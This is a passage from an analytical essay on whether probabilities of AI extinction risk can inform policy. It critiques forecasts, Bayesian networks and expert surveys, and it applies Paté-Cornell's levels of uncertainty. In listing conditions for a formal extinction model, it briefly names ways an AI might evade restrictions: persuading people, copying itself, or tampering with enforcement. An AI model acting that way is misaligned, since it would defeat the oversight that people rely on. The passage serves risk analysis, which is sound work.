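One of Hickman's examples shows how numbers can help, though not in the way she intended. She imagines a sceptic who puts extinction from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the risk to one in a thousand. These numbers contradict each other, because the attack scenario alone contributes

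0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman also calls the change a tenfold increase when it is a thousandfold one. Anyone can find both mistakes with a calculator. Had she written that the sceptic would become "much more worried", there would have been nothing to check.

Her other evidence is less relevant to extinction. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still predicting it wouldn't happen. That forecast concerned a familiar kind of event and resolved within three months.

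Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, though the Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) accused them of misunderstanding Bayesian probability. They object that P(doom) estimates have too little evidence behind them to justify costly laws. That evidence had not become much firmer by February 2026, when *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still described a notable lack of stable scientific consensus.

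Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to publish their process and evidence. A Bayesian network partly meets this request by showing which judgements produce the overall estimate. Hickman similarly commented that single forecasts are not a very good way to set out someone's model of the world. But a network built from sixty guessed probabilities only shows in more detail how someone reached a guess, without adding evidence for it.

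### What a model would need to include

Better theory might supply the missing evidence. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what a formal model would need before it could test one argument for extinction. The argument is that almost any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether this is true, but they give five conditions that any informative model must meet:

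1. Its builders have at least tried to make it a reasonably accurate picture of the real problem.
2. Things people care about, such as humans and harm, are not basic building blocks. A model in which the AI chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" assumes away the difficulty of specifying a goal.
3. The AI can change or dismantle almost anything in its surroundings.
4. Some outcomes represent human extinction.
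5. The AI has a way around restrictions. For example, it might persuade people to act for it, copy itself, tamper with whatever enforces the restrictions or exploit something its designers didn't know about.

Each condition makes the model more complicated. To prove anything, researchers would also need to find the AI's best strategy for a given goal and show that it is close to the best possible. They can do this for toy problems and some kinds of poker. The real world meets all five conditions but is far too complicated for such a proof. Researchers could run experiments instead, but these might require building increasingly powerful AI, which is the danger under study. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to show whether AI poses a risk of extinction.

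They allow for two exceptions. AI systems may never be able to pursue a goal to such extremes, or researchers may be able to split the question into independent parts that simpler models can handle.

Bayesian networks of AI risk don't meet the conditions, because they contain no AI acting in an environment. In the toy network, "catastrophe" is a label given a 60% probability if both safeguards fail. The network can combine that judgement with others, but it can't test whether a misaligned AI would get around its restrictions. If researchers tested parts of the argument separately, a network could combine their results.

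### Paté-Cornell's six levels

Risk analysts in other fields don't always calculate a probability. *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) distinguishes six levels of treating uncertainty, numbered 0 to 5.

| Level | What the analyst provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hazard and the ways it could cause harm | The MTAIR map |
| 1 | The worst case, without a probability | Human extinction |
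| 2 | A plausible upper bound | The bowtie preprint's 30.1%, with every input at the top of its range |
| 3 | A best estimate | Carlsmith's original 5% |
| 4 | One risk curve, which gives the chance that losses exceed each possible amount | The yearly chance that cyberattacks cost over $1 million, over $1 billion and so on |
| 5 | A family of risk curves that shows disagreement about the curve itself | A separate cyberattack curve for each expert |

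How much to quantify a risk depends on the decision. Identifying a hazard can be enough to justify a cheap precaution, but a regulator comparing two expensive safeguards may want risk curves.

A network of the whole AI argument can support level 0, since it lists the ways a catastrophe could happen and what each depends on. Many such networks have a single yes-or-no outcome, so they can't produce a curve over different amounts of loss. The Analytica model resembles level 5 because it shows a spread of probabilities instead of a single one. But its spread comes from the opinions of the reviewers Open Philanthropy asked, whereas in a study of earthquake damage, each curve can come from a rival geological theory backed by records of real earthquakes. Showing the reviewers' opinions side by side is still useful, because a government can then check whether its decision depends on which reviewer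 is right.

### Testing for false precision

A reader can test a published probability by changing something that shouldn't matter much, most easily the wording, and checking whether the conclusion still holds. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as usual. "Catastrophic" could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion of damage or the collapse of privacy, so anyone who wants to use the 10% to argue about deaths would first need to ask the experts about deaths alone.

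Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar example from Metaculus, where forecasters put the chance of human–machine intelligence parity before 2040 at 96%. The question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast but think it means little for policy.

Changing the structure is more work, but adding one arrow changed the toy network's result by more than six percentage points. The choice of panel can also change the decision. In the opening example, a government would reject the $50 billion measure if it used the median superforecaster's estimate and accept it if it used the median AI expert's. If the measure cost $5 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.05% and both medians would exceed it, so the government would accept the measure whichever panel it used.

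The six inputs behind the Analytica model's 9.15% are mostly round numbers, such as 65% and 80%. If each is accurate only to within 2.5 percentage points, their product could be anywhere from 7.2% to 11.4%. Rounding alone therefore makes both decimal places meaningless. Even if the reviewers agreed with one another, the inputs would justify nothing more precise than "about 9%". Modellers should keep the extra digits while they calculate, to limit rounding errors, and drop them when they publish.
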